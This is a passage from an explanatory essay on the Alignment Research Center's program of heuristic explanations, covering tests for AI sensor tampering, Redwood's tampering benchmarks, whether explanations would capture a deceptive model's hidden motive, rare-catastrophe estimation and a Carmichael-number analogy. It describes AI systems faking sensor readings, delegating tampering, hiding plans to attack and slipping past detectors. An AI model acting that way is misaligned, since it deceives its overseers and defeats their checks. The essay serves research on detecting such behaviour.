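Under the presumption of independence, a link between two things is a separate part of a heuristic explanation, which a sub-explanation can keep or drop. An explanation could therefore cover each sensor reading without covering the two together. Filan wondered whether he had misheard this, and Xu agreed that it sounds absurd. In the Alignment Research Center note, the sub-explanation keeps the part that traces the correlation between the sensors to variation in the diamond's safety and drops the part that traces it to variation in tampering. Christiano thought this looked plausible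 for simple methods in the same family as covariance propagation. He had "mostly put it on the backburner" until the details of explanations were clearer, and he told Vaniver that he was less sure of this strategy than of the general direction of research.

The rule would also fix the false alarm about the thief stuck in an air duct. A sub-explanation could no longer leave out the duct, because the duct is the only reason the camera shows a diamond on that input.

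### Five levers

Xu's toy example shows how this would affect an AI's choice of plan. A robber of a kind not seen in training is on the way, and the AI controls five levers, all off. Turning on the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. Each lever costs $1 to flip.

Of the 32 ways to set the levers, 11 turn on both sensors, and in seven of those the robber gets the diamond. An AI looking for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will flip levers 4 and 5 for $2, because the wall costs $3.

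Under the two-sensor test, the AI would have to reject the $2 plan, because a sub-explanation can account for each sensor through its own lever and leave out the link between them. The wall is the cheapest plan that passes the test.

Xu wanted a plan that flipped the first three levers and decided it didn't much matter whether the plan also flipped the other two. Christiano's rule would probably flag a plan that flipped all five, since a sub-explanation could attribute one reading to lever 4 and the other to lever 5 and leave out the wall. This false alarm would do little damage, because the owner has a simpler plan available and might well want to know about an AI that fakes readings unnecessarily.

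### Where the histories meet

The test works only if every harmless history passes through the same step. Suppose that instead of a single quantity $D$, the predictor has one quantity for "nobody came" and another, $W$, for "a wall stopped the thief". The formula for the joint reading then contains a term $W^2$. If the clean set has no robberies, $W^2$ is 0 throughout it, so a sub-explanation can drop that term while still using $W$ to account for each sensor. The detector then flags a case where the wall stopped the thief, just as it flags tampering.

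*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary robot named Rob. Rob understands exactly how the predictor works on trusted examples and knows nothing else. He follows the computation behind one sensor's reading on a new input and then guesses the other readings. If the diamond is there, he recognizes the step where the predictor computes that it is, and he expects the other sensors to agree. If the reading is fake, he doesn't recognize the computation that produced it and can't guess what the other sensors will show.

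Rob succeeds only if the predictor computes once whether the diamond is there and uses the result for every sensor. Roger and colleagues aren't sure that this idea is coherent without further assumptions. They also warn that a predictor might use an entirely different structure for unfamiliar situations, in which case Rob would recognize nothing even when the diamond was safe.

Tampering through a single shared cause is harder to judge. The AI's wish for the diamond to appear doesn't count as a shared cause, because Xu requires explanations to name what the AI did to each sensor. But Xu's arithmetic assumes that false readings are independent, an assumption Christiano's version doesn't need. In his diagram, a single robber tampers with both sensors, and the test still catches the tampering because explaining the clean set hardly ever required the link from that robber to the two readings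 together.

How often the shared cause operated in training matters more than whether there is one. Suppose that when the diamond is absent, a power surge turns on both sensors 0.2% of the time. Surges then account for about 0.2% of the joint readings. With a tolerance of 0.1%, every sub-explanation has to include the link from a surge to both sensors, so an AI that caused a surge on purpose would not trigger the alarm. Raising the tolerance to 0.3% would restore the alarm, but the owner would have to know roughly how common surges are. A third sensor that fails independently would cut accidental agreement from one in a million to one in a billion, but it would not help with surges that affect all three.

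A fake diamond of the right weight is even harder to detect. The camera and scale readings both trace back to the same fact, that an object that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the pedestal. With a real diamond, they might trace back to exactly the same fact. To notice the swap, a detector would need readings that depend on more than looks and weight. For example, it could treat yesterday's picture and today's as two sensors. The pictures normally match because the same object was there on both days, but after a swap they match because somebody copied the object. Roger and colleagues note that a single camera recording video can count as several measurements in this way. Christiano expected the real world to contain a very rich set of such relationships, but nobody has shown which ones would be enough.

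### Half-finished tampering

The second remedy uses the evidence that bad tampering may leave, so it does not depend on a common step. When someone protects a diamond badly, the thief takes it and every sensor shows that it is gone, but bad tampering may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi, who heard the idea discussed at ARC, calls this the fragility of sensor tampering. Roger and colleagues, who credit ARC with much of their thinking, similarly hope that, for any way of tampering, a poor attempt would be reasonably likely to leave evidence.

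To use this, one would delete some of a plan's actions and have the predictor forecast the result. If the sensors disagree under any partial plan, the full plan probably involves tampering. With the five levers, the sensors never disagree under the wall plan, since both are off in any incomplete version and on in the complete one. But if we delete lever 5 from the tampering plan, the first sensor is on and the second is off.

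The clean set would not need to contain anything like the new defense for the test to work. Matolcsi's nanobot battle would probably pass, because if only half the battle took place, the thief's swarm would leave with the diamond and all the cameras would show it leaving. He thinks the idea is clever and might be useful in some cases, but he has four objections.

Matolcsi supports testing for deception by disrupting a model's plans or internal states, but he doesn't see what this has to do with the rest of ARC's program. If plans were in English, anyone could delete half the sentences without a theory of heuristic explanations. Even if plans were in a code that people can't read, he expects that researchers could make crude deletions, or add noise to the model's internal states and look for signs of deception, which some people call getting the AI drunk. As he understood it, a good explanation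 was supposed to provide a more principled way to delete parts of a plan, or parts of the reasons why it works. As far as he knows, nobody at ARC explored how to do this, though he says he may have misunderstood the proposal.

A plan with 50 actions has about a quadrillion subsets, too many to test one by one. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, because a more efficient search could probably replace testing them all. In a simple case where faking each of two sensors takes ten actions, all of them necessary, deleting any one of those actions leaves one sensor faked and the other not faked, so 50 trials, one per action, are enough. But if the AI faked each sensor in two independent ways, no single deletion would expose the tampering, and the search would have to try larger deletions.

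The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If we remove the payment from the plan, nobody turns up, the thief takes the diamond and every camera shows the theft. So partial versions of this plan look as coherent as partial versions of an honest one.

One could instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera", and check whether the forecast becomes incoherent. But the explanation of an honest defense also contains facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the forecast would become incoherent without that fact. If it did, honest defenses would fail the test too.

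Other remedies face the delegation problem too. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, one simple way to tamper with the sensors is always available, which is to build an agent that tries to. A planner has some chance of finding it, however well people protect the sensors. ARC would postpone such cases rather than reject a method because of them. If the helper has to tamper deliberately, a method that catches deliberate tampering might extend to the helper. People could also watch the AI's actions closely for signs of delegation and ask trusted AI systems to defend the sensors. These tactics are reasonable, but they depend on people recognizing delegation, and an AI that hires a cleaning company may have an innocent reason.

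Suppose the robber tries to take the diamond and rig both cameras, and the AI stops all of it. If we delete the action that protected the second camera, the robber rigs that camera, and the two cameras may disagree. The AI's honest defense then looks like tampering. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has proposed no solution. Roger and colleagues concede that their own version has the same weakness. They would like to train an AI to protect the measurements from other people, but the test can't distinguish that protection from an attack.

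The two-sensor test might do better here. The cameras worked in training because nobody attacked them, and now they work because the AI defended them. If the predictor has a single step for "the camera works", whatever the reason, the defense passes as the wall did. Without such a step, the detector can drop the new link and raise a false alarm.

The second remedy also misses tampering that can't be partly carried out. If one action, such as the power surge, turns on both sensors, the only partial plan is to do nothing, and both sensors then show that the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that some types of tampering may never leave evidence, even when they fail.

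| What the AI does | Two-sensor test | Partial-plan test |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the thief in a new way | No alarm if the predictor has one step for "the diamond is safe" | No alarm |
| Also defends the sensors from the thief | No alarm if there is one step for "the sensor works" | False alarm |
| Fakes each sensor separately | Alarm | Alarm |
| Fakes both with one action | Alarm if that cause was rare in the clean set | Misses it |
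| Hires people to fake them | Alarm if the explanation covers what they do to each sensor | Misses it unless one can delete parts of the explanation |
| Puts a replica on the pedestal | Misses it unless other readings distinguish the two objects | Misses it if the swap is a single action |

The second remedy requires less of the explanation, but it misses more kinds of tampering. Using both would catch more tampering than using either alone, but the owner would have to deal with the false alarms of both.

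### First detectors built on the two ideas

Roger and colleagues built a simple detector from each idea. Their main test set consists of short computer programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault still holds a diamond, by its shine, its hardness and the printed list of contents. A small language model learned to predict the measurements. The measurements were always right in a trusted set of programs, but some programs in a larger untrusted set removed the diamond and faked all three.

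For the second remedy, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed. They hoped that successful tampering would look like failed tampering inside the model. Given one example with a real diamond and one in which all three measurements were fake, the probe gave the real one the better score about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

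For the first remedy, Roger and colleagues used exclusion fine-tuning. They kept training the model to predict each measurement on every example, but when training it to predict whether all three would be positive, they left out the untrusted examples where all three were positive. This resembles Christiano's rule, which requires an account of each sensor on the new input but takes the account of the sensors' agreement from training. The method ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. A version that also dropped the individual predictions on the excluded examples did so 90% of the time, so Roger and colleagues think it unlikely that their reasoning explains the result.

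They also tried both detectors on stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes fools the auditors. The probe did better there than any of their other methods but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. These results give some support to the idea that tampering leaves traces inside a model, but almost none to the idea of a common cause, because it isn't clear that exclusion fine-tuning ever used one.

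The probe would also be harder to train on a capable AI, because it learns from failed tampering. An AI under pressure to produce good readings will rarely fail when it tampers. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves, which may be feasible even if they can't fake every sensor at once. Another option is to train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings, in an environment where its tampering does less harm.

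### When the AI improves the sensors

Both remedies assume that the route from the diamond to the sensors stays the same, so harmless changes to that route are still a problem. Filan's example is an AI that keeps human observers healthy. The two-sensor test might tolerate this change if the predictor has a step for "the observer is paying attention" and curing a cold is just a new way to reach it. A new type of camera probably would not use an existing step, because light from the diamond would reach the final picture by a route that never appeared in training.

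The second remedy also fails when the AI installs better cameras. Suppose it replaces two old cameras with two that can see in the dark. If we delete one replacement, the remaining new camera shows a diamond at night while the old one shows nothing. Because the sensors disagree, the harmless upgrade looks like half-finished tampering.

Xu would leave such upgrades to people, but the AI could still help them get what they need. Strawberries sometimes appeared in front of people during training, so a person could ask for one to appear for the normal reason, and might think better after eating it. A person could ask for iron in the same way. Xu thought it might be unclear how to ask for a better camera like this, and he wasn't sure whether that was a problem.

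Xu's plan for a sixth camera was to use the first five to check a fresh clean set, though he told Filan that he mostly considered this outside his current scope. He described the new set as one in which the people are alive according to all six cameras, so a defective sixth camera that always shows living people would agree with the other five on every example. If the owner then replaced the five old cameras one at a time with the same defective model, each replacement would pass, and eventually none of the cameras would show what was really happening.

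The diamond is absent in half of the examples in Xu's two-sensor arithmetic, and a set like that would expose the defective camera immediately. An owner can take a diamond out of a vault to test a camera, but the diamond stands for people who are alive and well, and nobody can arrange for them to be dead in half of the examples. Testers would have to rely on recordings of deaths that happen anyway, or on dummies and staged scenes, which a sophisticated camera might treat differently from real deaths.

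## Whether the explanation would reach far enough to include deception

Every test so far starts from an explanation somebody has already found, and it can only detect changes in what that explanation covers. If the explanation is only that the day-50 model behaves nicely when people ask it to, it would also cover a nice-looking answer on day 50, and the detector would raise no alarm.

Matolcsi suspects that ARC's program is most likely to fail here, and he explains why in the first of his three critical posts about ARC's plans. The post drew several early replies and a much longer one in 2026, by which time ARC had changed its account of what an explanation has to contain.

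### Facts with no reason inside the network

If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, it will probably continue with "Obama", because one name usually followed the other in the training text. Anyone explaining the network has to take this pattern as given, since the 2008 election and the politics that led to it, which help explain the pattern, are not in the network. Matolcsi calls such a fact an empirical regularity.

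Once an explanation may contain facts like this, it isn't clear what rules out the claim that matters most, which is that the model behaves nicely in tests whenever the prompt asks it to. Someone could call that just another regularity in the data. Matolcsi points out that such an explanation would not help against deception.

As he describes it, ARC's plan at the time was for researchers to write a loss function that scored explanations, and for a program to search for one with a good score while the model trained. The plan did not specify in advance which parts of the model's behavior to explain. The search would have a budget equal to a fixed percentage of the computing used for training, and it would find the easiest and most important pieces first. ARC hoped that by the time the budget ran out, the search would have explained every part of the model's behavior where deception could hide.

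### Where a limited search would spend its effort

For a deceptive model, the search has to break "the model is nice in tests" into two claims, that the model wants power and that seeming nice in tests helps it get power. It's hard to see what would reward this step. Suppose the score measures only how well an explanation predicts the model's behavior in training, and the model behaved well on all of the million training prompts that asked it to. "It behaves well when asked" already predicts all of this behavior. Adding the motive would make the explanation longer without improving its predictions, so the search would do better to work on something else.

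A score that rewards deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. Matolcsi imagines a model that uses two facts, that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. Deriving both from gravity seems better than listing them separately. But a search rewarded for this may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. That could take far more compute than training the model did, and the search might never reach the deception.

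Searching only the model's own thinking and ignoring its knowledge of the world doesn't help much. The two may not be separable, and people sometimes need the model's knowledge, for instance to estimate how often it will see the signal it is waiting for to start a coup. Models may also, like people, have many habits whose causes they don't know, and these could use up the whole budget. Matolcsi concludes that the score would have to depend on what the model understands, and he worries that this treats networks too much like people. He says such a score would make no sense for the tiny networks ARC was studying, which pick out the second-largest number in a list.

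ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe. A trusted but slow model, like the one in safe distillation, would judge whether each of the suspicious model's actions was catastrophic. ARC would treat the two models as one and explain why the combined model almost never outputs "catastrophic". A motive for betrayal matters far more to that question than gravity does. But the search for an explanation would need a way to trace the verdict back to the parts of the suspicious model that affect it, and Matolcsi reports that ARC had no actual plan for doing this.

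### Explaining by goals

Even a search that finds the right parts of a model may stop too early. Matolcsi expects to find food in a store in the morning because the store employs fairly competent people to stock the shelves, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He sees no other concise way to explain such events in a world full of agents, so an explanation of why a diamond appears on camera will also have to rely on somebody's goals at some point.

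The danger is that an explanation relies too much on goals. "The vault has a competent AI whose goal is to make the cameras show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. Xu's rule that an explanation must name the steps excludes this explanation, but the rule is harder to apply when the AI delegates. Suppose the AI hires a security company and knows only that the company wants its fee and usually gets results. Matolcsi expected ARC to answer that an explanation needs to contain only as much as the AI knows. The explanation would then stop at the company's goal, and it would be the same whether the guards caught the thief or rigged the camera.

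The 2026 reply under his post, evidently by Christiano because its writer had returned to ARC, concedes much of this. Christiano writes that if an AI builds another AI to do a job, neither people nor the first AI will know whether the new one is aligned. He doesn't claim that aligning the first system guarantees anything about its successors. ARC would try to give good alignment methods to AI researchers, just as it does to human ones. So even a complete explanation of one model might not cover deception by another system that it builds or hires.

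### The comparison with training

An early reply in the thread tried to show that the problem of allocating effort must have a solution, because ordinary training already solves a similar one. A network doesn't have enough weights to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object. It has to compress these facts into something general, while simply memorizing that "Obama" follows "Barack". Nobody tells the network which facts to compress and which to memorize. The training algorithm keeps lowering the loss, and the network ends up with a workable division.

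The hope is to find a loss function for explanations that runs parallel to training and would treat a fact as basic only if the model does. A deceptive model works out from its aims and situation that behaving well is useful for now, so it doesn't treat its good behavior as basic. A parallel explanation would therefore have to include that reasoning.

The response, apparently from Matolcsi, was "I still don't see it, sorry." If training favors simple networks that fit the data, it isn't surprising that it learns a productive model of the world, but this preference doesn't necessarily remove scheming. Searching for explanations is harder because the search must reliably explain scheming, even though doing so doesn't improve the model's performance or make anything simpler. It must also avoid wasting effort on other things that are equally irrelevant to performance.

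This objection is strong if the score depends only on how well the model performs. It is weaker if an explanation also has to predict what happens inside the network, because the date check is present there even if it never changes an answer in training.

Another possible way around the problem was to ask only questions about computation. One network could generate realistic inputs from random numbers, a second could act on them, and a third could judge whether the action was catastrophic. How often the third network outputs "catastrophic" is then a purely mathematical question. But the network that generates the inputs learned from real text, so explaining it raises the "Obama" problem again. After more thought, an ARC researcher who had been defending the program agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid empirical regularities.

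### A standard for explanations

Later in 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the matching sampling principle, which gives a more concrete standard for what an explanation should achieve. *Competing with sampling*, an ARC post, states the principle for networks with any weights, and in this version the estimator also receives an explanation.

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\pi$ be an explanation of it, which may be about as long as $\theta$ but not much longer. The estimator $\mathbb{G}$ gets the weights, the explanation and enough time for roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The network's input has two parts, a context $c$ and the rest, $x$. The principle says that for any weights there is an explanation with which

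$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right side is the average squared error you get by running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and averaging the outputs. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" about half the time, 10,000 runs typically give an error of about half a percentage point.

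The estimator has to do well on average over random contexts, so $\pi$ has to contain something that helps with many questions at once. If there were only one quantity to estimate, $\pi$ could just state the answer.

The estimator also has to be mechanistic, so it can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument from the weights gives an average output of 0 for a network with 100 input bits, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to give $100/2^{100}$, which is practically 0, unless the explanation includes a reason for the other outputs to be 1.

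ARC argues that the estimator needn't lose under this rule. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple argument suggests 50%. The gap is too large to be luck, so it should have a cause. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself, or check as many as it has time for and count the rest as 50%.

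### Building the explanation during training

The principle would be of little use if an explanation existed but nobody could find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", in which a program monitors training and builds $\pi$ in roughly the time training takes. At worst, this would about double the cost of a model.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had earlier given some reasons to expect this. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, a random search should find it as quickly as a random search would find the model. Explanations can be larger than the model, though. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a pattern in it may require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells. Other patterns arise because of gliders, small shapes that travel across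 the grid. Gliders can only affect the overall pattern much if they often arise by chance, so a search that takes as long as the simulation should find them too. The post calls this plausible but still names finding explanations as the main technical risk.

Watching the training is also meant to deal with a model whose reasoning is hidden in its finished weights. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer argues that it may be completely infeasible to extract everything a model knows from its weights, but feasible to record each thing as the model learns it. If a hostile plan depended on a scientific fact that no person knew, the explanation would have acquired that fact when the model did.

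Training usually begins with a long stage in which the model learns to predict text, so the explanation has to begin there too, before the model has any particular task. Matolcsi raised the problem that if a company has stopped training models from scratch and only adapts an old one, nobody recorded how the old one learned, and thought ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model.

### Explaining the computation and assuming only the data

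Christiano's 2026 reply is much clearer about which facts need an explanation. When Matolcsi wrote his post, ARC expected to treat some logical facts as basic, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees that this was worrying, because if the queen's value needs no explanation, "the model tells the truth" might not need one either.

ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. That includes chess, where an estimator should be able to work out how much less likely a program is to win after losing its queen. ARC counts only facts about inputs from an unknown source as empirical regularities, so if it can't explain a chess program, it can't attribute the failure to the data.

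The estimator becomes a family of estimators, $\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi)$, where $X$ is the quantity to estimate, $\pi$ is the explanation and $m$ is the amount of computation allowed. If $X$ has no special structure, as with the average output of a random network, $\pi$ can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, Christiano hopes for a single $\pi$ of about a trillion parameters that makes the estimates accurate for typical questions about the network. A larger $m$ gives better estimates with the same $\pi$.

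The search no longer has to decide which behaviors are worth explaining, because $\pi$ has to capture all the structure that the network learned. The network also has endless details with no structure behind them, and the estimator uses its budget $m$ on those. A deceptive model learned its motive and the steps that check whether it is safe to act, so both would belong in $\pi$ even if they had never improved an answer in training.

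But the explanation only has to be accurate on typical questions, and a question about betrayal may not be typical. If only one question in a billion depends on the branch of the network that leads to an attack, an explanation that left out the branch could still answer nearly all the others correctly. Christiano allows that a very specific question, one that takes $n$ bits to state, may need another $n$ bits of advice on top of $\pi$. "How likely is a catastrophe?" is a short question, so the extra advice could be short too, but the search would still have to find it.

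### Why "the model is always nice" costs too much

For facts about the data, Christiano's rule is to prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of weights can store it. "The model $M$ always behaves nicely when we ask it to" looks just as short in English, but to treat it as a fact about the data, we would have to suppose that the world draws inputs at random and throws away any on which $M$ would misbehave. Stating that hypothesis exactly requires a description of $M$, so it is about as complicated as $M$ itself. No reasonable learning method would choose it over simpler alternatives.

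The lemma about dates in the day-50 example rests on a simple fact of this kind. That fact and the weights together explain the good behavior in training, so we don't have to assume it.

Including deception in the explanation is harder when the model recognizes training from subtle cues, because the explanation needs those cues as well. Without them, an estimator working from the weights would predict attacks in training that never happened, and this error would be a sign that something was missing. Christiano plans to learn whatever facts about the environment are needed to predict the model's loss, and he thinks these would cover at least everything the model could have learned. For outside tools, the explanation would likewise contain a fact such as "the calculator gives correct results", which researchers would learn from examples.

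No one could record every fact about the world, so some choices about effort remain. Christiano says this part has had less attention than the others. He thinks ARC could test this part fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and he expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail here first. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it.

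The 2026 account answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line better than anything ARC had before, because it requires far more of the explanation. Christiano acknowledges this, writing that the changes make the program look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

### What ARC can explain so far

ARC's strongest results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends covariance propagation to also track relationships among three or more internal quantities at a time. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would beat it in a wider network. For a fixed number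 of layers and a small enough error, the best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has similar results for several other random problems and has started a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on its methods for random networks.

These results all use an empty $\pi$, so ARC needs trained networks to find out whether $\pi$ would include a learned motive. In 2025 its researchers were working on a two-layer network with a random first layer and a trained second layer. They had found a way to write the needed structure into $\pi$ and believed they could learn it during training, but they hadn't finished a method for computing the estimate from it.

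ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Researchers used the weights of a ten-parameter network to work out that, on lists of two numbers, it errs about once in 13,000 cases. Measuring this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also checked whether it had explained the network fully, by adding up the surprising facts its argument had to assume. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that ARC had to look up counted as one bit, and a coincidence accurate to one part in 2,000 counted as about 11 bits. The total was around 40 bits, which is plausibly about as much as training had to select for to produce such an accurate network. By this standard, ARC considers the network fully understood.

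That analysis checked each region of possible inputs separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. Researchers could still do this for a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers by using approximate symmetries, and ARC believes it more or less understands that network. It does not fully understand a network with 432 parameters that handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers have identified what five of its 16 hidden units do, including one that tracks the largest number so far, but most of the rest have denser connections. A model with a trillion weights is about 30 billion times the size of the 32-parameter network, the largest trained network that ARC more or less understands.

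People did most of this work by hand, but ARC's plan requires an automatic method that scales. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC couldn't yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone. Winer says continued failure on small examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Predicting failures before they happen

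ARC does not yet have the explanation, and it now prioritizes a different use of it: the early warning in Winer's plan, which relies on estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic.

Sampling is no use for very rare failures, but *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, compared with around $10^{18}$ to see the catastrophe directly.

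Deception could make this estimate far too low. If a model's decision to attack causes all three conditions at once, they aren't independent, and the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation has to include the decision that links the conditions to avoid this error. Estimating rare failures therefore doesn't avoid Matolcsi's original problem, because a hidden motive can make the estimate wrong just as it can make a detector miss an attack.

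Some evidence, all from random networks, suggests that estimation from weights works for rare events. Using about as much computing as drawing 5,695 samples, ARC's method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. That many samples would almost never include such an event. In small trained language models with one to four layers, Hilton and his colleagues found that methods using the model's internals did better than simple sampling, but the best methods using only inputs and outputs did better still.

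Small probabilities can also be smaller than an estimator's ordinary error. If the estimate is off by one in 10,000, we can't use it to distinguish a model that attacks once in a million uses from one that never does.

Anomaly detection was supposed to address a risk that the new priority leaves open. A clever model might fool the catastrophe detector, and training against the detector's verdicts would then reward successful deception. *Competing with sampling* briefly describes a combined plan. Let $C$ be 1 when the detector rates an output catastrophic, and let $A$ be 1 when it rates an output safe for an unusual reason. Developers would train the model to keep the larger of $C$ and $A$ low, so that an output had to look safe for the normal reason. ARC has mostly put $A$ on hold, and a working estimator of $C$ alone would predict only failures that the detector can recognize.

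In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the related aim of predicting how a model will generalize to situations that developers can't stage. Most methods train a model on the situations available and then adjust the training in the hope that the model behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants to estimate the model's behavior in those other situations and train on that estimate. Christiano expects this would help, if it worked, even if ordinary training always produced models that game their training.

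### The odds in August 2026

Christiano estimated a chance of about 10% that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI made its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real-world data, and to get estimates good enough for questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thought success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Overall, he estimated that ARC's next few years of work would reduce that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

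The estimate is close to what Matolcsi had heard from people at ARC, who usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance. Matolcsi himself put it at about 0%. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, and said that any higher number would have obliged him to keep working there, given the stakes.

Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, by some time between February and August 2027. ARC made a similar forecast earlier in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, predicting significant progress within six months on defining an explanation and on checking whether a behavior happens because of it. In 2026 ARC still had no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Winer could not say how the check would work.

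## Whether two different mechanisms can always be told apart

Even if ARC finds an explanation that reaches a model's motive, the detector still has to decide whether a new output came from the usual cause or a different one. Every test described so far depends on a computer being able to decide this in a reasonable time. In a 2022 post for ARC, Christiano asked what would happen if two causes were different but no efficient test could tell which one was at work. He didn't have a clear example, and the closest he could find concerns prime numbers.

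### Numbers that pass as prime

Cryptographic software needs primes that are hundreds of digits long, and nobody can check numbers of that size by searching for their factors. The Fermat test avoids the search. To test a number $n$, pick a random smaller number $a$, raise it to the power $n$, and divide by $n$. If the remainder is $a$, the number passes:

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

Repeated squaring makes this fast, taking only about 1,000 squarings for a 300-digit number. A prime always passes. Composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, usually fail, but some pass with an unlucky choice of $a$. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with $a = 2$, but a second try with $a = 3$ shows that it is composite.

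Trying another value of $a$ doesn't help with 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes for every $a$. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime $p$ does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$, and so does $a$ raised to any multiple of $p-1$. For the three primes in 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if $p$ is one of these primes and does not divide $a$, $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If $p$ does divide $a$, both remainders are 0. Therefore $a^{561} - a$ is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

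Such impostors are called Carmichael numbers. The blog post *Ghostbusting Old Factoring Ideas* defines one as a product $N$ of two or more distinct primes such that $p-1$ divides $N-1$ for every prime factor $p$. Only 43 Carmichael numbers are below one million, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone who tested random numbers in that range with many values of $a$ would accept about one impostor for every 1,800 primes.

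### What a search turns up

In Christiano's analogy, a number that passes the test is like a camera that shows smiling people. We see many ordinary numbers pass and explain it with the idea "prime", just as we explain the smiling faces with the idea "happy human". Carmichael numbers are like tampering with the camera, since both produce the usual result for a different reason.

Composite numbers that pass the Fermat test are rare, but a search for a number with a further property can still lead to one. Suppose you ask a computer for a prime above 3 that is a multiple of 3. No such prime exists, but a program that relies on the Fermat test will keep searching until it reaches 561, which passes, and return that. A vault's owner might unknowingly make a similar request by asking for a plan that keeps a diamond on camera when no lock or guard could stop the coming thief. ARC expected this to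 become more common, arguing that if keeping people safe gets harder and harder, plans that only make them look safe will eventually outnumber plans that work.

In the online discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter argued that this is a gap in the AI's abilities, not an alignment problem. On this view, a model trained without Carmichael numbers is like one trained without examples of some exotic way of interfering with cameras, and more data would fix both. Christiano answered that he wasn't worried about interference the model can't foresee, because a search won't choose a plan for an effect that the model doesn't predict. But a program that runs the Fermat test can predict that 561, a Carmichael number, will pass. Similarly, a predictor might use the reasoning it learned on ordinary cases to correctly predict that a plan will lead to good footage, even though nothing in its computation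 distinguishes a safe diamond from a rigged camera.

The commenter doubted that a model that simulates the physical world could be like this, since it would have to represent the tampering to predict its effects. The commenter thought it would take a much stranger model, such as a tangle of specialized rules of thumb. Christiano agreed that such a model would be bizarre and that researchers should be able to rule it out somehow. But he wanted methods that work even in the worst case, so a strange example would still matter to him.

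### Better tests and where they come from

Good tests for primes do exist. The Miller–Rabin test starts like the Fermat test and then looks at the steps along the way. For 561 and base 2, the last steps are

$$2^{140} \equiv 67, \qquad 2^{280} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{560} \equiv 1 \pmod{561}.$$

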